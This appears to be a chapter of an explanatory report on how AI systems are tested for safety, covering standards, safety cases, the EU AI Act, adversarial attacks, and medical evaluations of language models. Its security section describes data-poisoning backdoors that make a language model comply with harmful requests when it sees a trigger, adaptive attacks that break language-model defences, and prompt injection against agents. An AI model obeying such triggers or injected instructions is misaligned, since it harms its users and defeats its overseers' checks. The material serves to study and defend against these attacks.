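ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the car industry's rules to AI and moves much of the work from the code to the data. Engineers set safety requirements for the learned component, use them to set requirements for the data, and keep checking both after release. For a pedestrian detector, a safety requirement might be to miss no more than 2% of people when visibility is 100 metres. The matching data requirement might be 5,000 foggy test pictures from streets not in the training data.

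The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a similar approach for aircraft, called learning assurance. Developers must justify their choice of data, show that the model works on data it was not trained on, and check that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one they trained. EASA groups AI by its authority. Level 1 assists people, level 2 works with them as a team, and level 3 makes decisions itself. EASA's 2024 guidance covers the first two levels, and in November 2025 it proposed its first formal rules for AI in aviation. SAE and EUROCAE, which write industry standards for aircraft, formed a joint group in 2019 to produce a certification process for machine learning.

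These documents give engineers something more useful to examine than code coverage, but no general formula for how many foggy images are enough to test with, so the developer has to justify the number for each system. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, makes that justification its main requirement. The developer must write a safety case and have an independent assessor check it, but the standard does not prescribe a fixed set of tests with pass marks.

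### The safety case

A safety case states what the developer claims, gives the evidence, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. One branch of the delivery drone's safety case might read:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When visibility is above 120 metres, the drone strikes a person on fewer than one landing in 100,000 |
| Argument | The drone does not land in thicker fog, and the test landings were like those in real use |
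| Evidence about fog | In a fog chamber, the drone refused to land in all 500 trials below 120 metres |
| Evidence about landings | It made 300,000 test landings in 2,000 gardens without striking anyone |

By the rule of three, 300,000 landings without a failure are just enough to support the claim at 95% confidence. An assessor then looks for ways the claim could be false even if all the evidence is true. The gardens may all have been in one town, or the tests may have ended before autumn, when wet leaves stick to the lens. The developers may have retrained the detector after the last landing. In the fog chamber, 500 trials without a failure are still consistent with the drone landing in fog up to once in 170 attempts.

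A safety case lets a developer combine simulations, outdoor tests and design analysis, and it shows where one is missing. It also suits learned systems, because it does not require anyone to read their rules. But the developer chooses the claims and usually selects the evidence, so a safety case can look complete when it is not.

### When the conclusion comes first

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had already drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave examined it for the British government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and found it full of errors. He concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the design flaws and prevented the deaths.

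According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case became paperwork to confirm that assumption. When BAE Systems handed over its work, about 40% of the hazards were still open and 30% unclassified, and it did not make this clear to its customer. The outside adviser, QinetiQ, did not properly check the work.

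Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong, and making them shorter and easier to understand. He also wanted the people who operate the aircraft to have a larger part in writing them.

Developers of AI systems face the same temptation. A fleet with millions of good miles may seem safe anyway. One protection is to pay assessors to find mistakes and let them run tests they choose themselves. Another is to write down in advance which results would defeat the claim, such as a single landing in thick fog for the drone.

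### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes testing a legal duty for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Before a system goes on the market, they must test it against measures and thresholds set in advance to suit its purpose.

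The system must also be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level throughout its life, and as resilient as possible to faults and to errors in its surroundings, for instance through backup systems. The Act requires providers to design the system for human oversight and to help overseers stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output.

Unlike the engineering standards, the Act does not divide its high-risk class into levels. A program that ranks job applicants and one that controls a city's gas supply face the same general duties, so any difference in what they must do depends on what counts as "appropriate" for each. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but they are late. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the delay helped cause the duties to be postponed.

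The postponement came in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as controlling electricity supply or sorting emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
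| Systems for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and AI developed solely for scientific research. It also leaves cars, aircraft, trains and ships mostly to their own laws, which are meant to adopt matching requirements later. The 2026 regulation added machinery to this group, with matching requirements due by 2 August 2028. So the Act's testing duties do not apply directly to driverless taxis, delivery drones or weapons.

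The exemption for older systems covers a whole model, including units not yet sold. A company that sells one unit of a program for controlling electricity supply in November 2027 can still sell identical units to private firms in 2035 without meeting the new duties. A significant design change ends the exemption, so a company that repairs a dangerous flaw may have to bring the whole system up to the new rules. This gives it a reason to make the smallest repair it can.

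## What changes when someone is trying to make the system fail?

The failure rates in safety standards describe accidents, which happen by chance. An attacker can search for an input that makes the system fail and then use it every time. A failure that would otherwise happen once in a billion uses may then happen on every use.

### The average and the worst case

Suppose a program has been trained to check X-ray images of airport bags for weapons. Its developers test it on 10,000 bags in which staff have hidden a weapon, and it misses ten, or 0.1%. In all ten, the weapon is in the same unusual position. About one in a thousand smugglers would get through if they packed the way the staff do, but a smuggler who learns about that position would get through every time.

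Two formulas express the difference. If *p*(*x*) is how often input *x* occurs and *L*(*x*) is the loss when the program handles it, then

average loss = the sum of *p*(*x*) × *L*(*x*) over all inputs,

worst-case loss = the largest *L*(*x*) among the inputs an attacker can reach.

If a miss counts as a loss of 1, the scanner's average loss is 0.001 and its worst-case loss is 1. The second formula has no *p*(*x*) because the attacker chooses the input.

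Random tests rarely find the inputs an attacker would look for. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of showing a failure. The rule of three doesn't help either, because an attacker makes conditions in use differ from those in the tests. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failures, but an attacker does not care how rarely an input occurs naturally.

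Testers can seldom calculate the worst case exactly, so they search for inputs that make the system fail. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this search gives only an upper limit on robustness. If testers can repack 30 of 100 bags so that each fools a baggage scanner, the scanner withstands attack on at most 70, and a better attacker may fool it with more than 30.

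Such searches are useful for ordinary safety too. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful attacker can't make a system misbehave, that is strong evidence that it won't misbehave by chance. This applies only to conditions the attacker could produce, so an attack on the drone's pictures doesn't test whether a cold battery would make it fail.

### Stating who the attacker is

No system withstands an attacker who can do anything, so a claim that a system is secure has to state which attackers it means. This statement is a *threat model*. It covers the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and resources. The delivery drone might need two:

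| | Parcel thief | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make one drone land in the wrong garden | Ground the whole fleet |
| Access | The area around the landing place | The training data and the update server |
| Knowledge | What the company has published | The full design, including its defences |
| Resources | A few hundred pounds and a weekend | Specialists and several years |

NIST (2025) divides the goals of attacks on machine learning into stopping a system from working, making it give wrong results, and extracting private information from it.

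Without a threat model, an attack's success rate means little. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, warns against comparing rates across different attackers or goals. An attack that works 90% of the time for someone who can already edit a drone's software may matter less than one that works 5% of the time for any passer-by. The attack's effect also matters. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) says researchers should report whether they have shown a change inside the model, a changed plan or action, or actual harm. For example, a sticker that changes one label in one picture may never affect a car's braking.

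Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a password, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by using the system. The assumption is reasonable even when the attacker is a parcel thief, because designs leak, and a system that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand a less informed one with the same access. Testing only against a less informed attacker does not show that the system would withstand a fully informed one.

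### Altered inputs and false signals

The most studied attacks alter a system's input, for example with stickers that make a program misread a stop sign. Researchers had mostly tried these on academic models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports the first large set of tests on commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store the location of a sign once they detect it, so an attack that works only for a moment may not be enough. Testers therefore need to attack the whole system as well as its recognition program.

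An attacker can also interfere with a sensor's signals without changing the scene. Jamming overwhelms a satellite-navigation signal with noise, while spoofing replaces it with a false one. A drone can usually detect that it has lost the signal and switch to a fallback, but a false position may look normal.

GPS jamming and spoofing already affect aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, about 57 a day, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in one month. Interference disrupted Dutch aviation on 9 November 2026, and RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) identifies a Russian ship as the likely source. RNTF is a foundation that campaigns for backups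 to GPS. In the same month, the US Government Accountability Office found that the Federal Aviation Administration has more to do to prevent such attacks (GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*). Much of this interference comes from armed forces competing with one another, so an aircraft can encounter hostile signals even if nobody is targeting it.

Drones and aircraft often have integrity checks that compare each satellite position with the one they expected. In *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, Panda (2026) simulated a drone that a learned program steered to a goal among other moving aircraft. A search program looked for false satellite positions that would disrupt the flight as much as possible while triggering such a check on only about 5% of readings.

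| Error in the satellite position | Flights that reached the goal | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | – |
| Simple wave pattern | 59% | Almost 1.0 |
| Found by the search | 28–29% | 0.50–0.56 |

A detector with a score of 1.0 separates attacked flights from normal ones perfectly, while a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The errors found by the search also raised the median collision rate from 2% to 70–72%. Other detectors, which monitored the drone's movements, mostly flagged only 10% to 15% of the attacked flights.

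A developer who tested the checks only with the wave pattern would have concluded that they worked almost perfectly. The checks measure how unusual a position looks, but the danger depends on how strongly the steering program reacts to it, so even a small error can be dangerous at the wrong moment.

Panda's attacker had considerable advantages, however. The attacker could search for weaknesses by running repeated flights against the same steering program, and the attack adjusted its errors using data from the drone in flight. The tests were all in simulation. The study reveals a gap in the checks but doesn't show how easily someone could exploit it outdoors.

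### Corrupted training data

Attackers can also plant examples in a system's training data before the system exists. Some of these attacks create a *backdoor*, which makes the system misbehave only when its input contains a certain trigger, such as an odd phrase. Without the trigger it works normally, so it passes the usual tests.

Language models learn partly from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, which would make large models harder to corrupt. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training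 adjusts). The training text included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 planted documents but succeeded with 250 for every model size. The largest model learned from 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of them, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set. If attackers had needed 0.0035% for the largest model too, they would have had to plant about 5,400 documents.

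The researchers chose gibberish, a fairly harmless result, because it is easy to measure during training. In a second experiment, they gave an existing model extra training to refuse harmful requests, and planted examples that taught it to comply when it saw a trigger. Again, the number of planted examples mattered far more than their share. However, further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor, and the study doesn't show that the same number of planted examples would work on models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

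Testers cannot find a backdoor by trying every trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and a computer that tried a million a second would need about four years to get through them. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of their Air Force study, therefore recommends making the data hard for attackers to reach and monitoring the system in use for a general drop in performance. Testers can check the monitor by planting a backdoor themselves, but a monitor that looks for a general drop could miss a backdoor that affects only one type of target.

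Claims that a defence removes backdoors need careful reading. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate such defences, found that only a small fraction had been tested against recent attacks.

### The software around the model

Someone who breaks into the drone company's update server can replace the detector on every drone without having to fool it. They might also steal an employee's password, or hide a flaw in free software the developers use. The National Academies say such ordinary threats often outweigh the new ones AI brings, and call strong cyber defence the first line of protection against most attacks on the AI itself.

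NIST's classification leaves ordinary cyberattacks to other guides, so a team that relied on it alone could test the model thoroughly and never check who can log in to the server. The two kinds of test belong together, because a break-in may also give an attacker the data or design details needed to fool the model.

### Why passing a fixed set of attacks proves little

Developers often test a defence with already published attacks, but those were designed for earlier systems. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an *adaptive* attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works.

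Defences have repeatedly passed their original tests and then failed against adaptive attacks. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes three rounds of this in machine learning research. Adaptive attacks broke ten methods of detecting altered inputs, then seven of nine defences from a single conference, and then another thirteen. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

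Later results are less extreme but show the same pattern. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against hidden instructions in the material that an AI agent reads. Some defences that did well against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones. Those tests used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the result does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

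In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had AI attackers try to manipulate AI agents in 21 scenarios. On the first attempt, 0% to 1% of attacks succeeded. When the attackers could see the agent's replies and try up to 15 times, 8.3% to 19% succeeded. The extra attempts alone could explain much of the increase, even if seeing the replies didn't help, since an attack that works 1% of the time has a 14% chance of working at least once in 15 independent attempts. Either way, a test that allows only one attempt understates the danger unless real attackers also get only one.

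Test results also depend on who attacks. Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three AI attackers and found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best attacker found alone. An average over scenarios can also hide a serious weakness. Two of the defending models had similar overall results, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against one and 7% against the other.

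### A guarantee against small changes

Certified robustness is the one approach that gives a guarantee instead of a failed search. It proves that no attack of a certain kind can change the answer for a given input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe a version that works with neural networks of any size:

1. Make many copies of a picture and add different random noise to each.
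2. Run the network on every copy.
3. Give the most common answer.

Suppose the network gives the most common answer on a share *p*_A of noisy copies, and the runner-up on a share *p*_B. No change to the picture smaller than *R* can then alter the final answer, where

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5, *p*_A is 0.99 and *p*_B is 0.01, then *R* = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

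The proof works because a small change to the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't win over many votes. For these numbers, the first answer keeps at least the following share:

| Size of the attacker's change | Lowest possible share of votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1.0 | 63% |
| 1.16 | 50% |

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in every colour value, with values running from 0 to 1. A radius of 1.16 is small on this scale. Within that radius, an attacker who alters a whole colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels evenly can change each value by less than one of the 255 steps of brightness. A sticker that covers 1% of the picture and changes each value there by 100 steps makes a change of about 15, or 13 times the radius.

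The guarantee also makes the system less accurate and slower. On a standard set of photographs in a thousand categories, with noise of 0.5, the method was right on 57% of the pictures and provably right against every change up to 1.0 on only 37%. Nobody can calculate *p*_A exactly for a neural network, so testers estimate it from a sample, and the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. By the rule of three, 300 noisy copies that all get the same answer are just enough to show a share of at least 99% with 95% confidence. A camera that takes ten pictures a second would need 3,000 runs of the network each second.

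A certificate shows that the answer stays the same, but the answer may still be wrong. If the network labels a crouching child as a dog on 99% of the noisy copies, that mistake gets the same radius of 1.16. The certificate also doesn't cover a backdoor with a large visible trigger, a false satellite position or a break-in. The basic method allows the same amount of change in every direction, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on protecting regions of other shapes. Even so, a certificate rules out a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has invented yet.

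### AI in industrial control

A successful attack on the computers that run a dam, a waterworks or a power station could harm a whole city. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives advice on using AI in such places.

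The agencies advise operators to consider first whether they need AI. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, because the models are not reliable enough and can invent information. For other uses, testing should start on equipment built for testing, then move to realistic systems with real hardware. The AI should run on the live system only after these tests, and testing should continue there. Operators should also have people regularly attack the AI to find its weaknesses, and update their threat models to include altered inputs and poisoned data.

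Much of the advice aims to limit what an attacker could achieve by fooling the AI. Operators should prefer to send data out of the control network to the AI, without giving the AI a permanent connection back into the network. They should set limits at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and keep a person involved in any active control. CISA and its partners warn that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can get worse before operators notice them.

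One of their own examples, an AI system that predicts when a generator will need repair, shows how easily a threat model can leave out the attacker. The only risk listed is that staff might replace equipment too early, which is the likely result of an accidental false alarm. A saboteur would instead try to make a failing generator look healthy. Sending data only one way would not prevent this, because the false readings would travel in the permitted direction. The operators would need a second source of information, such as a separate vibration sensor or a regular inspection.

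The guidance is voluntary and sets no pass marks. It doesn't specify how long the attacks should last or how often they should be repeated, so an operator could follow all of it with either two days or two months of attacks a year. It also notes that existing AI standards mostly deal with office computing.

### What security adds to the testing owed

The developers of a security-critical system must run all the tests required for accidents. They must also write a threat model before testing and show it to whoever approves the system. The threat model should include the strongest attacker who could plausibly want to cause the harm. For the delivery drone, that may be a thief, but a power grid has to withstand attacks by a foreign state. When the opponent is an armed force, approval raises further questions about who may accept the risk.

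People who did not build the system should also make a serious attempt to break it. Carlini and colleagues observe that researchers who have worked hard on a defence find it easy to believe that it works. Outside attackers don't have that attachment, but they need the design documents, the model itself and enough time. The National Academies ask for a well-resourced team with the latest knowledge of attacks. Any report that no attack was found should state who tried, for how long and with what access.

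Comparing the findings of two teams that worked separately can also give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain unfound. If one team finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and six are the same, the second team has found half of the first team's list. It has therefore probably found about half of all the weaknesses, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four remain. If only two were the same, the estimated total would be 60, with 40 still unfound. Both estimates are probably too low, because weaknesses that are easy for one team to find are often easy for the other.

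Finally, the tests have to be repeated because attackers, unlike natural hazards such as fog, learn. NIST points out that most defences for machine learning rest on experience instead of proof, so new discoveries may defeat them. Attacks also take less human effort as AI automates them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that AI agents could break 13% to 21% of a set of real published defences without human help, and models have improved greatly since then. Developers should test again after every change to the model and whenever someone publishes a relevant new attack.

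## Can general-purpose models be tested well enough for medical use?

A general-purpose model is a large AI model, usually a language model, built for many tasks. People can ask the same chatbot about a holiday, a contract and chest pain, so its makers cannot easily state an operational design domain, and testers do not know which conditions to cover. The evidence is better for narrow uses, such as prescribing a few skin creams under a doctor's supervision, than for open-ended medical advice.

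### High scores on hard cases

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which AI models play a panel of doctors. The panel asks for findings, orders tests and settles on a diagnosis, all in a simulation. Park (2026), on the Korean news site iNews24, reports these results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 22% unaided, 36% with textbooks and web searches |
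| Cases from US emergency departments | 80% | 47% |

Models also do well in exams. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models correctly answered 95.6% to 97.2% of 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination.

With 304 cases, chance would shift Microsoft's score by only about four percentage points either way, so it does not explain the result. But the journal picks its cases because they are puzzling and instructive, so those cases do not show how often a system would suspect a serious disease in patients who don't have one. Suppose a system recognises a rare cancer in 90% of the patients who have it and wrongly suspects it in 5% of those who don't. If two in every 1,000 patients with back pain have the cancer, doctors will get about 52 warnings for every 1,000 such patients, and 50 of them will be false. Testing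 the system only on patients with the cancer would reveal the 90% detection rate but none of the false warnings.

The emergency cases are closer to everyday practice, but Begeek's *DxO* (2026) notes that the panel brought only limited gains on them and that results depend strongly on the underlying model. A hospital that changed the model would need new results.

The comparison with physicians is also limited because they were generalists, and Park cites the objection that hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams. The score counts all errors equally, whether the system confuses two diseases with the same treatment or misses one that kills overnight. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center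 in Boston on a study with real patients.

### Removing the picture and changing the options

A different Microsoft team had already shown how a high score can mislead. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on medical questions that come with pictures, such as X-rays. The team picked 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture, then removed the picture or changed the answer options. Each question had five options, so random guessing would score 20%.

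| What GPT-5 received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question and picture | 66.3% |
| Question only | 37.7% |
| Question only, options in a new order | 32.0% |
| Question only, all four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 20.0% |
| Question and picture, all four wrong options replaced | 90.9% |

GPT-5 still scored well above chance without the picture, but only when the original wrong options were kept. It had probably learned which answers tend to go with which sets of options, or been trained on some of the questions, since many are online.

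A rough calculation shows how much this could inflate the normal score. Suppose GPT-5 answers a share *k* of the questions correctly by reading the picture, and guesses the rest as well as it does without one. Then *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.377 = 0.663, so *k* = 0.46. On these assumptions, a model that scores 66% would be reading the picture correctly in under half the cases.

In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the pictures in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new pictures may have been harder to read.

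Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 68 exam questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% to 84%, and Llama 3.3's from 81% to 43%. The other four models lost between 16 and 37 percentage points.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would keep its score, because the medicine is the same. This overstates the case a little, because people also find it easier to recognise a familiar right answer than to rule out four wrong ones, and the researchers did not give the altered questions to doctors. Still, the lower score is probably the better guide to practice, since patients don't come with a list of options that includes the right one.

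### Emergencies that look mild

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested it that month, when it ran on GPT-5-mini. The researchers wrote 60 descriptions of patients and gave the chatbot 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race and sex, any obstacle to getting care, and whether a remark played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

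It chose a less urgent letter in 52% of the emergencies. This figure comes from 64 answers about only two illnesses:

| Emergency | Answers that were not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Worsening asthma | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta (tested separately) | 0 of 128 |

The asthma patient had wheezed for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and in one version blood tests suggested that the patient's breathing was starting to fail. But the patient could still speak in full sentences, which the chatbot repeatedly cited as reassuring. The test therefore exposed a specific weakness in handling emergencies with a misleadingly mild sign, but it does not show that the chatbot misses half of all emergencies.

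Extra information could also do harm. In one scenario, a person had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. A message offering crisis help appeared in all 16 versions that omitted lab results and vital signs, but in none of the 16 that included them. In borderline cases, a remark playing down the symptoms raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same descriptions to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used only the basic version of each, and also had the descriptions rewritten in a patient's own words. For the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, the share of answers below D depended heavily on the form of question and answer:

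| Wording | Answer as a letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's own words | 21% | 50% |

Every failed prose answer in the bottom row was categorized as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". Many of these answers told the patient to be seen that day, or to check their blood sugar and go to the emergency department if it was high. A physician who checked 23 of the models' answers rated 20 as safe and did not agree that the asthma case needed the emergency department.

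So neither 17% nor 50% is the true failure rate. Advice to check your blood sugar works for a patient who has a meter and reports back, but it may fail one who is confused or alone. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want tests in which the model can ask questions and get scripted answers. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results do not show that it is safe. Even with the original wording and a letter answer, the newer models chose the emergency department in only 4 of 12 runs when the asthma patient gave symptoms but no measurements.

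### When facts arrive one at a time

In a real emergency department, a nurse learns about the patient piece by piece. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on conversations between nurses and patients. The models had to rate each patient's urgency on a five-level scale. The researchers scored agreement with the correct level so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They weighted errors by the square of their size, so confusing the most and least urgent levels counted 16 times as much as missing by one level.

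With the complete hospital record, the models scored 0.59 to 0.70. In a second test, each model read a conversation in stages and could choose when to commit to an answer. The best model scored 0.295 on 50 of these conversations and GPT-5.5 scored 0.280, compared with about 0.9 for three experienced clinicians.

The models mostly relied on the opening exchange about why the patient had come. Deleting later parts of the conversation hardly changed their scores. They could pick out warning signs from those parts when asked, but did not use these signs to correct the urgency level.

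Language models had generated these 50 conversations, and all five levels were about equally common, unlike in most hospitals. Clinicians wrote another 50, and the models did not improve significantly as they read more of those either. A developer who tested only on complete records would have missed the problem.

Developers have since replaced all the models in these stress tests. The tests with missing pictures and replaced options covered only models from 2024 and 2025, and the two triage studies from later in 2026 did not include the GPT-6 or Claude 5.5 generations. The percentages therefore don't show how often current models fail, but a hospital can rerun the same tests on the model it plans to use.

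### The same case a hundred times

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If a model is right 99% of the time on each case, the chance that it gets all 100 such cases right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

Two systems with the same average accuracy of 99% can also fail in very different ways. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of error on each of 100 cases, while model B is always right on 99 of them and always wrong on the last. If testers run each case once, both models will typically make one mistake. If they run each case ten times, A will make about ten mistakes spread over nearly as many cases, and B will fail the same case ten times. B's fault is easier to deal with because the hospital can avoid using B for that kind of case.

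Repeated runs can reveal a weakness that a single run can miss. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same asthma case 25 times and asked it to answer with a letter. It recommended emergency care four times, but it did so all 25 times when answering in prose. A tester who ran the letter version once would have had a 16% chance of recording a pass.

One remedy is to ask the model the same question several times and take the majority answer. If a model is right 80% of the time on a case, and its errors are independent, the majority of five answers is right 94% of the time. But if it is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. Voting therefore corrects occasional errors but reinforces mistakes the model usually makes. In Srirag and colleagues' test, voting over five answers improved none of the six models.

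Repetition matters even more for AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues score agents on how consistent they are between runs, how well they handle changed conditions, how predictable their failures are and how much harm those failures cause. They tested 14 models on general, non-medical tasks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. A medical agent therefore still needs repeated runs even if its average score has improved.

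### Knowing when not to answer

In the test without images, GPT-4o had the lowest score, 3.4%, because it usually refused to answer. GPT-5 scored 37.7% by answering anyway. In a hospital where an image file had failed to load, refusing would have been the right response. Most exams give no points for blank or wrong answers, so they reward guessing.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this in a test of factual knowledge. It counts the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and reports the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The last column applies its figures from October and November 2026 to 200 questions that a model cannot answer correctly:

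| Model | Share guessed | Wrong answers in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 118 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 22 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 8 |

The models also differ in how much they know, and a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%. A buyer therefore needs this score and a measure of the model's knowledge, both measured on medical questions. Whether a refusal is safe depends on what happens next. In a clinic, a doctor takes over, but someone at home at night may not seek help.

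The threshold for releasing a system also applies to single answers. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. Testers can check whether the model's stated confidence is accurate by grouping its answers by confidence level. About nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct, and the same should hold for questions about rare diseases and incomplete records.

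### A sepsis alarm that did worse elsewhere

Hospitals had a similar problem with an earlier, much simpler kind of AI. Epic, a maker of hospital record software, sold a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it. Wong and colleagues tested it independently at the University of Michigan's hospital and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

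Researchers measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time. Epic's documents reported 76% to 83%, but the figure in Michigan was only 63%. At the alarm threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised alarms for 18% of all patients, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

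Distribution shift can cause such a drop, because hospitals differ in their patients, when they order tests and how they record an infection. Epic has since revised the model. A general-purpose model may depend less on one hospital's records, but each hospital still needs to test it on its own patients, at first without showing staff the results. The hospital should count only warnings that come before doctors start treatment, because later ones come too late to help.

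### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The maker of a moderate-risk product usually has to show that the product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. The riskiest products need stronger evidence, generally from clinical studies.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks makers of AI devices to test them on data that were not used in training and that represent the intended patients. It also asks for separate results for groups such as women, older people and ethnic minorities, and for a plan to monitor performance after release. A maker can submit a list of planned changes to the model, with the tests each one must pass. If the FDA approves the list and tests, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

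Such a plan works if the maker controls the model. A company that builds a medical product on another firm's general-purpose model can follow the plan only if that firm keeps the tested version available and unchanged.

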